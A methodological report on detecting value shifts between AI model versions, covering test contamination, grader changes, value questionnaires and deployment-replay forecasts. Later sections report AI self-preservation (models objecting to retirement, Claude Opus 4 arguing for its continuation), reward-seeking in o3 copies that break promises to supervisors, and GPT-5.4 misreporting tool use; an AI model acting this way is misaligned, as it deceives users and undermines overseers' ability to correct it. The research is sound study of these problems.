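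Outside testers should therefore use the notice period to run the full set on the version being retired, collecting more answers per prompt than usual. They should also run a reserve of prompts they haven't needed yet. For models with downloadable weights, they can keep a copy of the exact files.

### Leaked test items

Test items can get into training data through public web pages or a developer's own logs, and the effect on scores can be large. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small Qwen model trained on a mixture that included six entire benchmarks, repeated three times, scored 10.8 points higher on average than the same model trained only on clean data.

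Unlike the questions in that experiment, value questions have no right answers to memorize, so the direction of the error depends on which answers leaked along with the prompts. If an older version's balanced answers got into the newer version's training data, the newer version would look more neutral on the test than it is elsewhere.

A gap between the public and private parts suggests a leak if the older version didn't show it. Suppose the older version flatters users in 20% of its answers on both parts, and the newer one does so in 12% on the public part and 19% on the private part. With 1,000 answers on each part, chance would rarely produce a seven-point gap. The one-point fall on the private part is the better estimate of the shift.

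This check fails if the private part has leaked too, and running private items through a company's API gives the company a copy. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends using withheld variants of test items or items written after the developer collected the training data. Developers can also search their training data for the prompts, but reworded versions are easy to miss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises reporting "no contamination detected" as the result of one method with a certain level of access, not as evidence that the data is clean.

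### Scores at a ceiling

If a model refuses to help with a cruel prank 98% of the time, the test has little room to show a stronger aversion to cruelty. A change that multiplies the odds of refusing by 1.5 would raise a 50% refusal rate to 60%, but a 98% rate only to 98.7%. The sign of this ceiling is that, on most prompts, two successive versions take the same stance in every answer.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how common saturation is among 60 benchmarks, most of them tests of ability. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the uncertainty in the scores, and classed 29 benchmarks as highly saturated, meaning that the test could no longer reliably separate the top models.

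That count depends heavily on how they measured uncertainty. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of test items with its square root. On a 1,000-item benchmark where the top model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%, their saturation index is 0.89 out of 1 with the square root and 0.03 with the actual number of items. The ranking of benchmarks barely changed between the two methods, so their finding that older and smaller benchmarks tend to be more saturated depends less on this choice than the count does.

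Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. With only four private benchmarks, this is weak evidence, but it makes sense that keeping a test secret would not stop scores from reaching a ceiling. The remedy is to add prompts on which the current version's answers are split, such as one about a prank the victim might enjoy. Some prompts that it nearly always answers the same way are still worth keeping as an alarm. For example, if refusals of a seriously harmful request fall from 99.9% to 98%, the model is complying 20 times as often.

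### A new grader

Suppose the old grader marked 12% of the older version's answers as flattering. The testers use a new grader for the newer version, and it marks 19% of that version's answers as flattering, which is seven points higher. When they run the new grader on the older version's stored answers, it marks 16% of them. Those answers haven't changed, so four of the seven points come from the change of grader.

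| | Older version's answers | Newer version's answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader | 12% | 14% | +2 |
| New grader | 16% | 19% | +3 |

If the old grader still runs, testers should fill in all four cells by scoring both versions' answers with both graders. Each row is a fair comparison because it uses the same grader for both versions. When the rows disagree, human labels on a sample of the disputed answers can show which grader is more accurate. Testers shouldn't subtract the same four points from every future score, because the new grader adds five to the newer version's answers. A net change of four points can also hide how many answers the graders judged differently. Out of 1,000 stored answers, the new grader might have flagged 70 that the old one passed and passed 30 that the old one flagged.

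A newer grader may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, although its written comments differed from one proposal to the next.

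Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 grading calls before anyone adopts a new grader. They advise against using the grader if more than half of its scores land on a single value. If its ranking of the items differs from the old grader's by more than repeated runs of one grader differ from each other, they recommend rescoring everything or keeping the old grader. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, testers can correct for it. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing much of their data, and they tested proposals, not value judgments. Small trials can also misjudge the size of a change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter on the 48 trial items but 0.73 stricter on the larger set. Value tests are small enough that testers can regrade every stored answer.

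Providers sometimes change a hosted grader without announcing it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) recommends mixing a fixed set of human-labeled answers into every grading run. The answers and labels stay the same, so only a change in the grader can change how often it agrees with the labels. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grader, the method correctly identified the grader as the source of the change in all 60 runs. When Li made the grading instructions stricter instead, the method did so in 110 of 120 runs.

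The best way to keep a grader from changing is to choose one with downloadable weights and store them on the testers' own machines. Testers may lose little accuracy by staying with an old grader, since Yang and colleagues found no reliable gain in any of nine comparisons between one MiniMax release and the next. But *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can become less accurate when the answers it grades change. Testers therefore still need people to label some of each new version's answers.

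### Replacing worn-out items

Testers eventually have to replace items that have leaked or on which scores have reached the ceiling. New items rarely give the same score as old ones, so testers run both sets on at least one earlier model version to link the scores.

Suppose version 1's answers favor the employer on 30% of the old items, and version 2's on 36%. On the new items, version 2 scores 44%. The eight-point difference between version 2's two scores comes from the items, since the model is the same. If version 3 then scores 47% on the new items, the shift since version 2 is three points, and version 3 would score about 39% on the old items. Comparing version 2's 36% with version 3's 47% would wrongly give a shift of 11 points.

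Converting scores from new items to old ones by subtracting points works in the middle of the scale but not near its ends. If version 2 scored 5% on the old items and 13% on the new ones, and version 3 scored 9% on the new ones, subtracting the 8-point difference would put version 3 at 1% on the old items. Dividing version 3's odds by the ratio of version 2's new-item odds to its old-item odds gives 3.4%, which is more believable.

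Running a second earlier version on the new items is a useful check. If version 1 scores about 38%, the eight-point difference holds up. If it scores 31%, the new items are probably measuring something else. When the old items have leaked, both linking versions must predate the leak. Linking requires earlier versions that still run, so testers should write replacement items well before those versions are retired. Replacing about a quarter of the set at a time leaves most of it in place to check whether the link is working.

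### How far scores move between releases

This work is necessary only if scores change noticeably from one version to the next. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using three generations each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used 200 fixed items from each of five benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social bias, stereotypes, toxic language and excessive refusal. Every model answered every item under three prompt templates: one asked the question plainly, one added a system message, and one asked the model to reason before answering.

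Between adjacent generations, the average score on a benchmark moved by 8.00 percentage points, up or down. To estimate the movement expected from chance, the researchers pooled each line's results across its three generations, as if nothing had changed, and simulated new scores 5,000 times. The simulated scores moved by 2.22 points on average, so the measured drift was 3.6 times as large. The drift stayed between 6.36 and 9.43 points when they left out any one benchmark or model line, and was 7.68 points between generations of the same size. Nearly half of the changes were declines, so a newer version isn't reliably better on these tests.

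Fan and colleagues state substantial limits. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard variants, and two of those used labels that the researchers derived by rule. They didn't check whether a different 200 items would give the same result. All of the models were open and small, with at most 12 billion parameters. The researchers saved only totals, so they couldn't compare two generations item by item. They describe the chance level as a reference point rather than a formal test.

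Some of the drift may also come from the format of the answers. The researchers cut off every answer after 64 tokens, even under the template that asked for reasoning first, and then took the last option letter in what remained. A model generation that produces longer reasoning could therefore lose points without any change in its values. That might help explain why Qwen's score on the truthfulness test fell from 51.3% to 24.7%, which is close to the score for guessing. The 8-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much values shift between versions, especially for large closed models.

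It is still good evidence against applying an old score to a new version, because a buyer who relied on the old score would have been wrong whatever the cause. Fan and colleagues recommend publishing each score with the exact model identifier and the test date, and retesting after any change to the weights, the model's size, the training recipe, or the way the model splits and formats its input.

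## Questionnaires: comparing the values that versions state

Testers can reuse value questionnaires that sociologists and psychologists have refined for decades, and compare models' answers with those of thousands of people. Questionnaires are also cheap enough to run on every version. But they measure only the values a model states. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between what models state and what they choose, so a shift in answers is limited evidence of a shift in choices.

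### From an answer sheet to a position

For the World Values Survey, researchers interview people in dozens of countries about religion, family, work and politics. The wave that ran from 2017 to 2022 has about 95,000 usable respondents. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic human values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranged them in a circle, placing values that people tend to hold together side by side and those that tend to conflict, such as self-direction and conformity, on opposite sides. The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 propositions with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. Answers are scored on an economic axis and a social axis. Some studies of ChatGPT's political lean over time have used this test.

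All of these questionnaires are scored in much the same way. In a Schwartz questionnaire, each item belongs to one of the ten values, and the score for a value is the average of the answers to its items. Each completed questionnaire therefore gives ten numbers, or a point in ten-dimensional space. A hundred completed by the same version give a cloud of a hundred points.

Before comparing scores, researchers usually subtract the average rating on each completed questionnaire, because some respondents rate everything highly. Suppose the older version averages 4.5 out of 6 on security and 4.0 across all ten values, while the newer version averages 5.0 on security and 4.5 across all ten. Security is 0.5 above the average in both versions, so the newer version gives higher ratings in general but the same relative priority to security.

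### Measuring the distance between two versions

The simplest comparison is the straight-line distance between the centers of the two clouds. It misses any change in how widely the answers vary. The 2-Wasserstein distance counts both. It comes from the cheapest way of moving the points of one cloud onto the other, where the cost of each move is the square of its length. If both clouds are roughly bell-shaped (Gaussian), it has an exact formula:

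$$W_2^2 = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2\big(\Sigma_2^{1/2}\,\Sigma_1\,\Sigma_2^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which hold the variance of each value and how much each pair of values rises and falls together. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the squared distance between the means, and the second measures how much one cloud must be reshaped to match the other.

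Take an invented example with two values scored from 0 to 1, which vary independently of each other.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition, mean | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Self-direction, mean | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Tradition, standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Self-direction, standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The means differ by 0.06 and −0.08, so the first term is 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01. When the values are independent, the second term is the sum of the squared differences between standard deviations, (0.20 − 0.10)² + 0 = 0.01. The total is 0.02, and the distance is its square root, about 0.14. Half of the squared distance comes from the change in the means and half from the narrower spread in answers about tradition.

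The second term also detects changes in how values are correlated. Suppose both versions have the same means and a standard deviation of 0.10 on each of two values, but the correlation between the values changes from +0.6 to −0.6. The older version tended to rate both high or both low, while the newer one tends to rate one high when it rates the other low. Comparing the values one at a time would show no change, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.09.

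The distance is never negative, so chance can only add to it. If testers took two separate batches of 50 sheets from the older version in the table, the means alone would typically be about 0.045 apart, nearly half of the 0.10 between the two versions. The distance also doesn't show which values rose or fell, so testers should always report the ten separate differences beside it.

The Gaussian formula can also miss a change in the shape of the answer distribution. Suppose one version answers 2 half the time and 4 half the time on a five-point scale, while its successor answers 3 three-quarters of the time and 1 and 5 one-eighth of the time each. Both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, so the formula gives a distance of zero, even though the older version always takes a side and the newer one usually doesn't. Plotting the answers to each item would show the difference.

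### 106 models beside 95,000 people

*Do LLMs Have Values?* applied this distance to 106 models. The researchers sent each model 150,000 queries. Each query combined a description of a situation, a survey item about one of Schwartz's values and a rating scale. The situations varied four pressures (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each, for 625 combinations. The researchers then placed the models and the World Values Survey respondents in the same ten-dimensional space.

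The two most dissimilar national groups of people were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. The difference in mean answers accounted for about 91.9% of the squared distance between models and people.

That percentage describes the gap between models and people, and it may not hold between one version and the next. The paper's finding that later generations cluster more tightly comes from plots of three lines of models: GPT-2 to GPT-4o and GPT-5, Qwen-7B to Qwen3-8B, and Llama-7B to Llama 3.1. Its figures for recent models fit this pattern less clearly.

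| Model | Spread of answers | Distance from the human mean | Highest-ranked values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism |
| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.083 | 0.909 | Self-direction, achievement, stimulation |
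| Qwen3-8B | 0.079 | 0.764 | Self-direction, stimulation, achievement |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.075 | 0.890 | Achievement, self-direction, universalism |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.067 | 0.684 | Achievement, benevolence, hedonism |

From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, the spread of answers grew by half. The overall decrease in spread across the GPT models therefore comes mainly from the change between GPT-2 and its successors. OpenAI never trained GPT-2 to follow instructions, and its answers may have been scattered only because it couldn't fill in a questionnaire. The spread of Qwen's answers hardly decreased between the two releases in the table, but their center moved closer to that of human answers. The two Llama models differ in size as well as generation, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of a new release.

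GPT-4o and GPT-5 are almost equally far from the human mean, but they rank the values differently. Two versions can be the same distance from that mean and still differ from each other, so a comparison of versions should compute the distance between them directly.

Comparing two versions that answered the same items avoids two problems that arise when comparing a model with people. The human cloud is the spread between people who each answered once, whereas a model's cloud is the spread of one model's answers across hundreds of situations. The researchers also had to translate World Values Survey answers into Schwartz's ten values. Comparing versions still requires assuming that the clouds are bell-shaped and that each item means the same thing to both versions. People who value stimulation tend to seek out new jobs and places, but nobody has shown that a model's rating of "an exciting life"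 predicts anything comparable.

Scores also change when models write out their reasoning before answering. Doing so raised their average hedonism score by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, and lowered power by 0.014. These changes are about as large as the change in tradition in the invented example, so a newer version could seem to have shifted only because it reasons by default. Testers can't always match the settings. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) switched reasoning off for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 but couldn't do so for Opus 5.5. If the older version allows both settings, testers can run it with and without reasoning to see how much of the apparent shift the setting explains.

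### Whether the answers measure anything stable

Much early work on models' politics made them choose from a list of answers. Röttger and colleagues challenged that practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), finding that models respond differently to value-laden political questions when they choose from a list than when they write freely. If a questionnaire has no neutral option, a version that would normally decline to take a side has to pick one, and its choice may be close to arbitrary. If its successor picks the other side, the measured position on the political compass changes, although users would notice no difference.

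Later studies extended the finding from format to answer length. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, had small models from five families respond to 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. In the short form, the model picked one of two actions, and the researchers inferred its values from those attached to that action. In the long form, the model listed 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those it valued most, and the researchers treated values that appeared earlier as stronger preferences.

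The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. Lists of 10 and 20 arguments also agreed more with each other than with lists of 5. Post-training made the models somewhat more consistent, and they were more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public controversies. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the scoring, since picking an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and a model may list its most conventional argument first regardless of which action it would choose. Some of it is noise, since one of the models, OLMo, had low agreement even between repeated long answers to the same dilemmas, which limits how closely those answers can agree with any other measure. Even so, testers who compare free-text answers from a terse older version and a wordy newer one may mistake the change in length for a change in values.

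*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much the format matters. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing its memory between conversations. Each model answered questions about every outcome in five formats, five times per format. One format offered a choice between two situations. Two others increased an option's drawback step by step until the model stopped choosing it, one with numbers and one with words. A fourth asked how much of one outcome was worth how much of another, and the last asked the model to predict its own choice.

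Hung then split up the variation in the scores and found that 87.6% of the variation between models' preferences depended on the format, while the other 12.4% held across formats. In simulated data with no format effect, the format's share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of runs. Dropping any one format or model left the format's share between 77.7% and 93.4%. Even with all five formats averaged, a model's ranking of the outcomes had a reliability of only 0.348, where 1 is perfect. By the same formula, a single format would have a reliability of about 0.10, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

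Hung did this work alone in a short research sprint, and the formats differ from one another far more than two ordinary opinion surveys do. Questions about shutdown may also be unusually sensitive to how they are asked, so attitudes to immigration could be steadier. The same logic still applies to comparing versions. If two versions answer the same questionnaire differently, something has changed, but a shift that appears in one format may not appear in another.

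### When a version won't fill in the form

Three of Hung's eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. The format also affected how many answers were usable, with 92.3% usable when the steps were in words and 71.9% when the question was about an exchange rate.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples of how abruptly a model can stop answering. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete a questionnaire in the role of an accountant who helps clients evade taxes. It rejected the role in all 173 recorded attempts, which no other model did. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered all 42 items of a worldview survey when given the survey alone, but declined when its own earlier dialogue came before the questions.

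Dropping refusals from the analysis can make values appear to shift. Suppose the older version agrees with a proposal in 40 of 100 responses and disagrees in 60, while the newer version agrees in 20, disagrees in 60 and declines to answer in 20. Among the answers given, agreement has fallen from 40% to 25%. But if the newer version would have agreed in all 20 responses where it declined, only its refusal rate has changed. Testers should report the refusal rate separately and give the newer version's agreement as a range, here 20% to 40%.

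### Stable words and stable behavior

Two versions can give the same answers and still differ. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, test each draft in conversations and stop when they saw nothing left to improve. Stroganov capped most runs at 20 rewrites but let one run of GPT-4o continue to 101. In that run, the prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words and typically about 30% of its distinct words were new at each step, but clarity, curiosity and honesty remained among the stated values throughout.

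Even this stability depends on how the researcher counts values. GPT-4o rarely used the word "honest" and instead wrote "accurate" or "transparent", which Stroganov counted as the same value. A search for "honest" alone would have missed it.

The lasting vocabulary describes the prompts, not the model's behavior under them. Stroganov also compared answers generated under the prompts before and after a rewrite. In all 20 comparisons for GPT-4o, a judging model could not reliably prefer either answer, so the results don't show behavior drifting while the vocabulary stayed the same. They are only weak evidence of steady values, because the judge was choosing the better answer rather than comparing the values in the two answers. The model's parameters also stayed fixed, whereas they change between released versions.

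In the runs where GPT-5.1 was told to improve itself, each new prompt soon kept nearly all the words of the previous one. Even so, the judge preferred the answer from the earlier prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons, often because the later answer was wordier, and preferred the answer from the later prompt in 3. Two of the 8 were comparisons with no prompt at all, and the numbers are small. Still, GPT-5.1's light edits seem to have changed its answers, while GPT-4o's heavy rewriting made no detectable difference.

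Two versions can state the same values and still behave differently, because value words are loose. Both may put honesty first when asked what they care about, but when a user shares a weak business plan, one may write that it will probably fail, while the other praises its ambition and mentions "areas to develop". Training can also set a model's self-description directly, through examples of how it should describe itself, without much effect on how it handles business plans.

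### What Claude models write about being retired

Claude models' statements about their own retirement show that even a clear shift can be hard to interpret. Anima Labs, a nonprofit that studies language models and campaigns for their preservation, has published 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about being retired. It reported that all the current models said they would prefer to continue, whatever the interviewer's disposition. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay for the same group, reports that newer models object significantly less than older ones.

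The newer models may object less because the attitude behind the objections has weakened, or because they have learned to report the same attitude more calmly. Starlight suspects that the models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company, to their detriment. The objection has weakened as an expressed value in either case, but the two explanations predict different behavior elsewhere. In fictional tests that Anthropic described, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, and resorted to misaligned behavior when it had no ethical option left. Newer versions should do less of this if the attitude has weakened, but may do as much as before if only the reporting has changed.

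Both readings remain possible, because Anthropic describes training models in how they relate to such circumstances as part of the remedy, and that training could change the attitude or only the answers. The circumstances have also changed. *Model Welfare*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model regarded retirement as acceptable if the company archives the weights instead of deleting them. Anthropic pledged in 2025 to keep the weights. A version trained on text about that pledge is therefore answering a question about a milder event than its predecessors were.

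The trend isn't uniform, either. Claude Sonnet 3.6, one of the older models, was generally neutral about retirement when Anthropic itself interviewed it. *Model Welfare* reports that when seven Claude versions rated their feelings on 18 topics, retirement and having no say over successors got the lowest ratings.

A similar case suggests how much results can depend on the test setting. Early Claude models often drifted into spiritual language when two copies talked to each other, and later ones seemed to have stopped. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) found such language in only 5% of Opus 4.5's two-copy conversations but in 98% of its monologues. The monologue rate then fell to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 and 3.5% for Opus 4.8, though other settings could still bring out the behavior. The change between versions was real, but it came later and was less complete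 than the original test suggested.

A simple next step for the retirement interviews is to add control topics, such as hostile users and tedious work. If the newer versions are also calmer about these, their general tone has probably changed. If only their answers about retirement have softened, a change in general tone is a poor explanation, though training aimed at that topic could have changed the answers without changing the models' attitude to retirement.

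### Checks before trusting a questionnaire shift

Before comparing versions, testers should measure how much one version's answers vary by chance. They can do this without running the questionnaire twice by splitting the version's answer sheets into two random halves, computing the distance between them, and repeating this a few hundred times. If distances as large as the one between versions often occur between halves of the same version, the difference between versions can be explained by chance. Each half should be as large as the batches in the real comparison, because smaller batches differ more by chance.

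Questionnaire items, like other test questions, need several wordings, and testers should look at the results for each wording separately. If agreement rises by 20 points on one wording and doesn't change on the other four, the average rise is 4 points, which can look like a general shift even though only one wording changed.

Reversal needs doing in two ways. Listing the options in the opposite order catches a version that leans towards whichever comes first. Reversing the statement catches a version that agrees more with everything:

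| Statement | Older version agrees | Newer version agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration strengthens the country | 60% | 70% |
| Immigration weakens the country | 30% | 40% |
| **Difference** | **30 points** | **30 points** |

The answers to both statements show that the newer version has become more likely to agree in general. The answer to the first statement alone would have suggested that it had become more favorable to immigration.

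A shift that passes all these checks is a real change in the questionnaire answers, but most users never ask a chatbot to rate statements on a scale. So testers should rewrite the items that moved as ordinary requests. For example, they could replace "Obedience is an important virtue in children" with a parent's question about what to do with a ten-year-old who argues over every rule. A grader then labels the stance of each answer. In one of the runs, testers cap the answer length for both versions, given what Nair and Wang found. If the free answers move in the same direction as the questionnaire answers, the shift probably reaches users. Otherwise, testers should report it as a change in how the version answers questionnaires.

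## Comparing what versions do in tasks and real conversations

Questionnaires don't measure the values a model acts on, so testers also have to compare how versions answer requests and carry out tasks. Their methods range from invented dilemmas to replays of real users' conversations.

### Requests that force a choice between two values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that *Values in the Wild* (2025) had found in Claude's real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three models write a request for each pair that forced a trade-off between the two. The models also wrote two variants of each request in which the user clearly favors one value. In one example, a user who presents to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to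 the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The final set had over 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Models give unreliable scores when asked for a number directly, so the scoring had two steps. Claude 4 Opus first read the request and described a range of possible answers for each value, from one that strongly opposes it (0) to one that strongly favors it (6). A grader then matched each real answer to the closest description.

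The paper measures disagreement on a request by the standard deviation of the models' scores, and counts 1.5 or more as high. With only two versions, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so a gap of three points or more counts as high. The standard deviation doesn't show which version favored the value more, so testers comparing versions also need the sign of the difference. If the older version scores 5 on honesty for the cloud request and the newer one scores 2, the shift is −3. Averaging these shifts over all the requests that involve honesty shows whether the newer version gives it less weight.

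To find each model's priorities, the researchers had Claude 4 Opus list the values that distinguished each answer from the other eleven. They sorted these values into 26 categories and counted them. Claude models stood out for ethical responsibility and OpenAI's for efficiency. Business effectiveness showed no clear pattern by company, though some models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others.

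These counts are worse than the 0–6 scores for comparing versions. They depend on which other models are in the group, so replacing one model can change the counts for the rest. They also come from the roughly 44,000 requests that divided the models most, so they are a poor measure of how often two versions differ overall.

Some of the differences came from outside the models. Claude 4 Opus refused many harmless biology requests that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology, mainly because Anthropic ran a separate safety filter on Opus. Anyone who tests versions through their public products is therefore comparing filters as well as models.

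Sharp disagreement between models can also point to a gap in the developer's written rules. All five OpenAI models broke the company's published rules on 9.7% of the requests that divided them most, compared with 0.7% of those where they largely agreed. The three models that judged this agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, often because they interpreted the rules differently. A developer should check whether the rules give a clear answer before treating a shift on such a request as a fault.

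### A designed conflict of loyalties

A version may keep a promise because its developers want honesty, or because it expects honesty to score well. Either way, it behaves the same as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two motives by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on that belief.

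Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is unreliable. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 interpreted the contrast between grader and users as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style. The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. These documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models respond, so the fine-tuned models have no behavior to copy.

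They train two copies of the same model. One learns that the grader rewards a feature f, such as double quotes in code, while users prefer the opposite. The other learns the reverse. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want } \neg f) - R(\text{grader wants } \neg f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

where R is the share of answers with the feature. If the first copy uses double quotes in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. The documents have to set two parties against each other, because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it.

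Højmark and colleagues applied this to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run aimed at capability, with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later copies sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The balance among those other three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

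The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either break the promise or fail the task.

| What the model learned | Early copy broke its promise | Late copy broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

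The late copy breaks its promise less often than the early copy when the grader rewards honesty, but more than twice as often when the grader rewards finishing the task. A model may treat an ordinary honesty test as one that rewards honesty, so a newer version could improve on the test and still become less honest where something else appears to be rewarded.

The method passed most of its checks. The researchers trained three models, each to please a known party, and the gaps generally favoured that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and their average gaps were larger than the originals', rising from 33 to 86 points for one and from 2 to 15 for the other.

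The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. If testers find no gap, the model's behavior may not depend on its grader, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. If one party's documents are more persuasive, they would distort the gap in every copy, so comparisons between copies are more reliable than any single gap. The method also requires fine-tuning each version, which limits most outsiders to models with downloadable weights.

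### Replaying real conversations

Both of those methods depend on somebody choosing the conflict. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from what users actually asked. Their method, Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI presented in June 2026, has five steps:

1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current version. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
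2. The candidate version writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the instructions for the grader of each kind, and counts how often the graders flag an answer. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new version and compares the results with the forecast.

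The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The graders covered 20 categories, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts after its release but before they looked at the outcomes.

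### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest thing to predict is whether a behavior will become more or less common. OpenAI usually relied on deliberately difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No version failed on any of those prompts, so the test could not show a change.

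A developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much. In the other 14 cases, where the change was smaller, the published figures show that the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times. The method's advantage therefore lies in detecting large changes.

Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and version. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others in every version. Based on the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with real rates was about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates were used as the forecast.

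Reusing the previous version's rates was also the comparison that the simulation failed to win. The researchers had registered the prediction that their forecasts would be more accurate overall, and the result gave it no support (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Some of the GPT-5.4 figures, in cases per 100,000 answers, show how uneven it was:

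| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating facts it had reasoned were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast suggested that this behavior had almost disappeared, but it had become three times as common. The audit step would have found the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, though the researchers established this only afterwards.

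### Where the errors came from

A replay can give the wrong rates because it doesn't reproduce the real product, or because users bring different conversations to the new version. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Any difference between the rates in that replay and GPT-5.4's real rates must come from the environment, such as a web search that returns different results. The difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the conversations.

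The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed answers and the software that serves users.

Tools are still hard to reproduce, because a candidate that can delete real files could do harm during the test. For coding agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to pick out the real transcript. The share of times it chose the simulated one rose from 11.6% to 49.5% when the simulating model could see the original conversation, the code at the time and past tool results.

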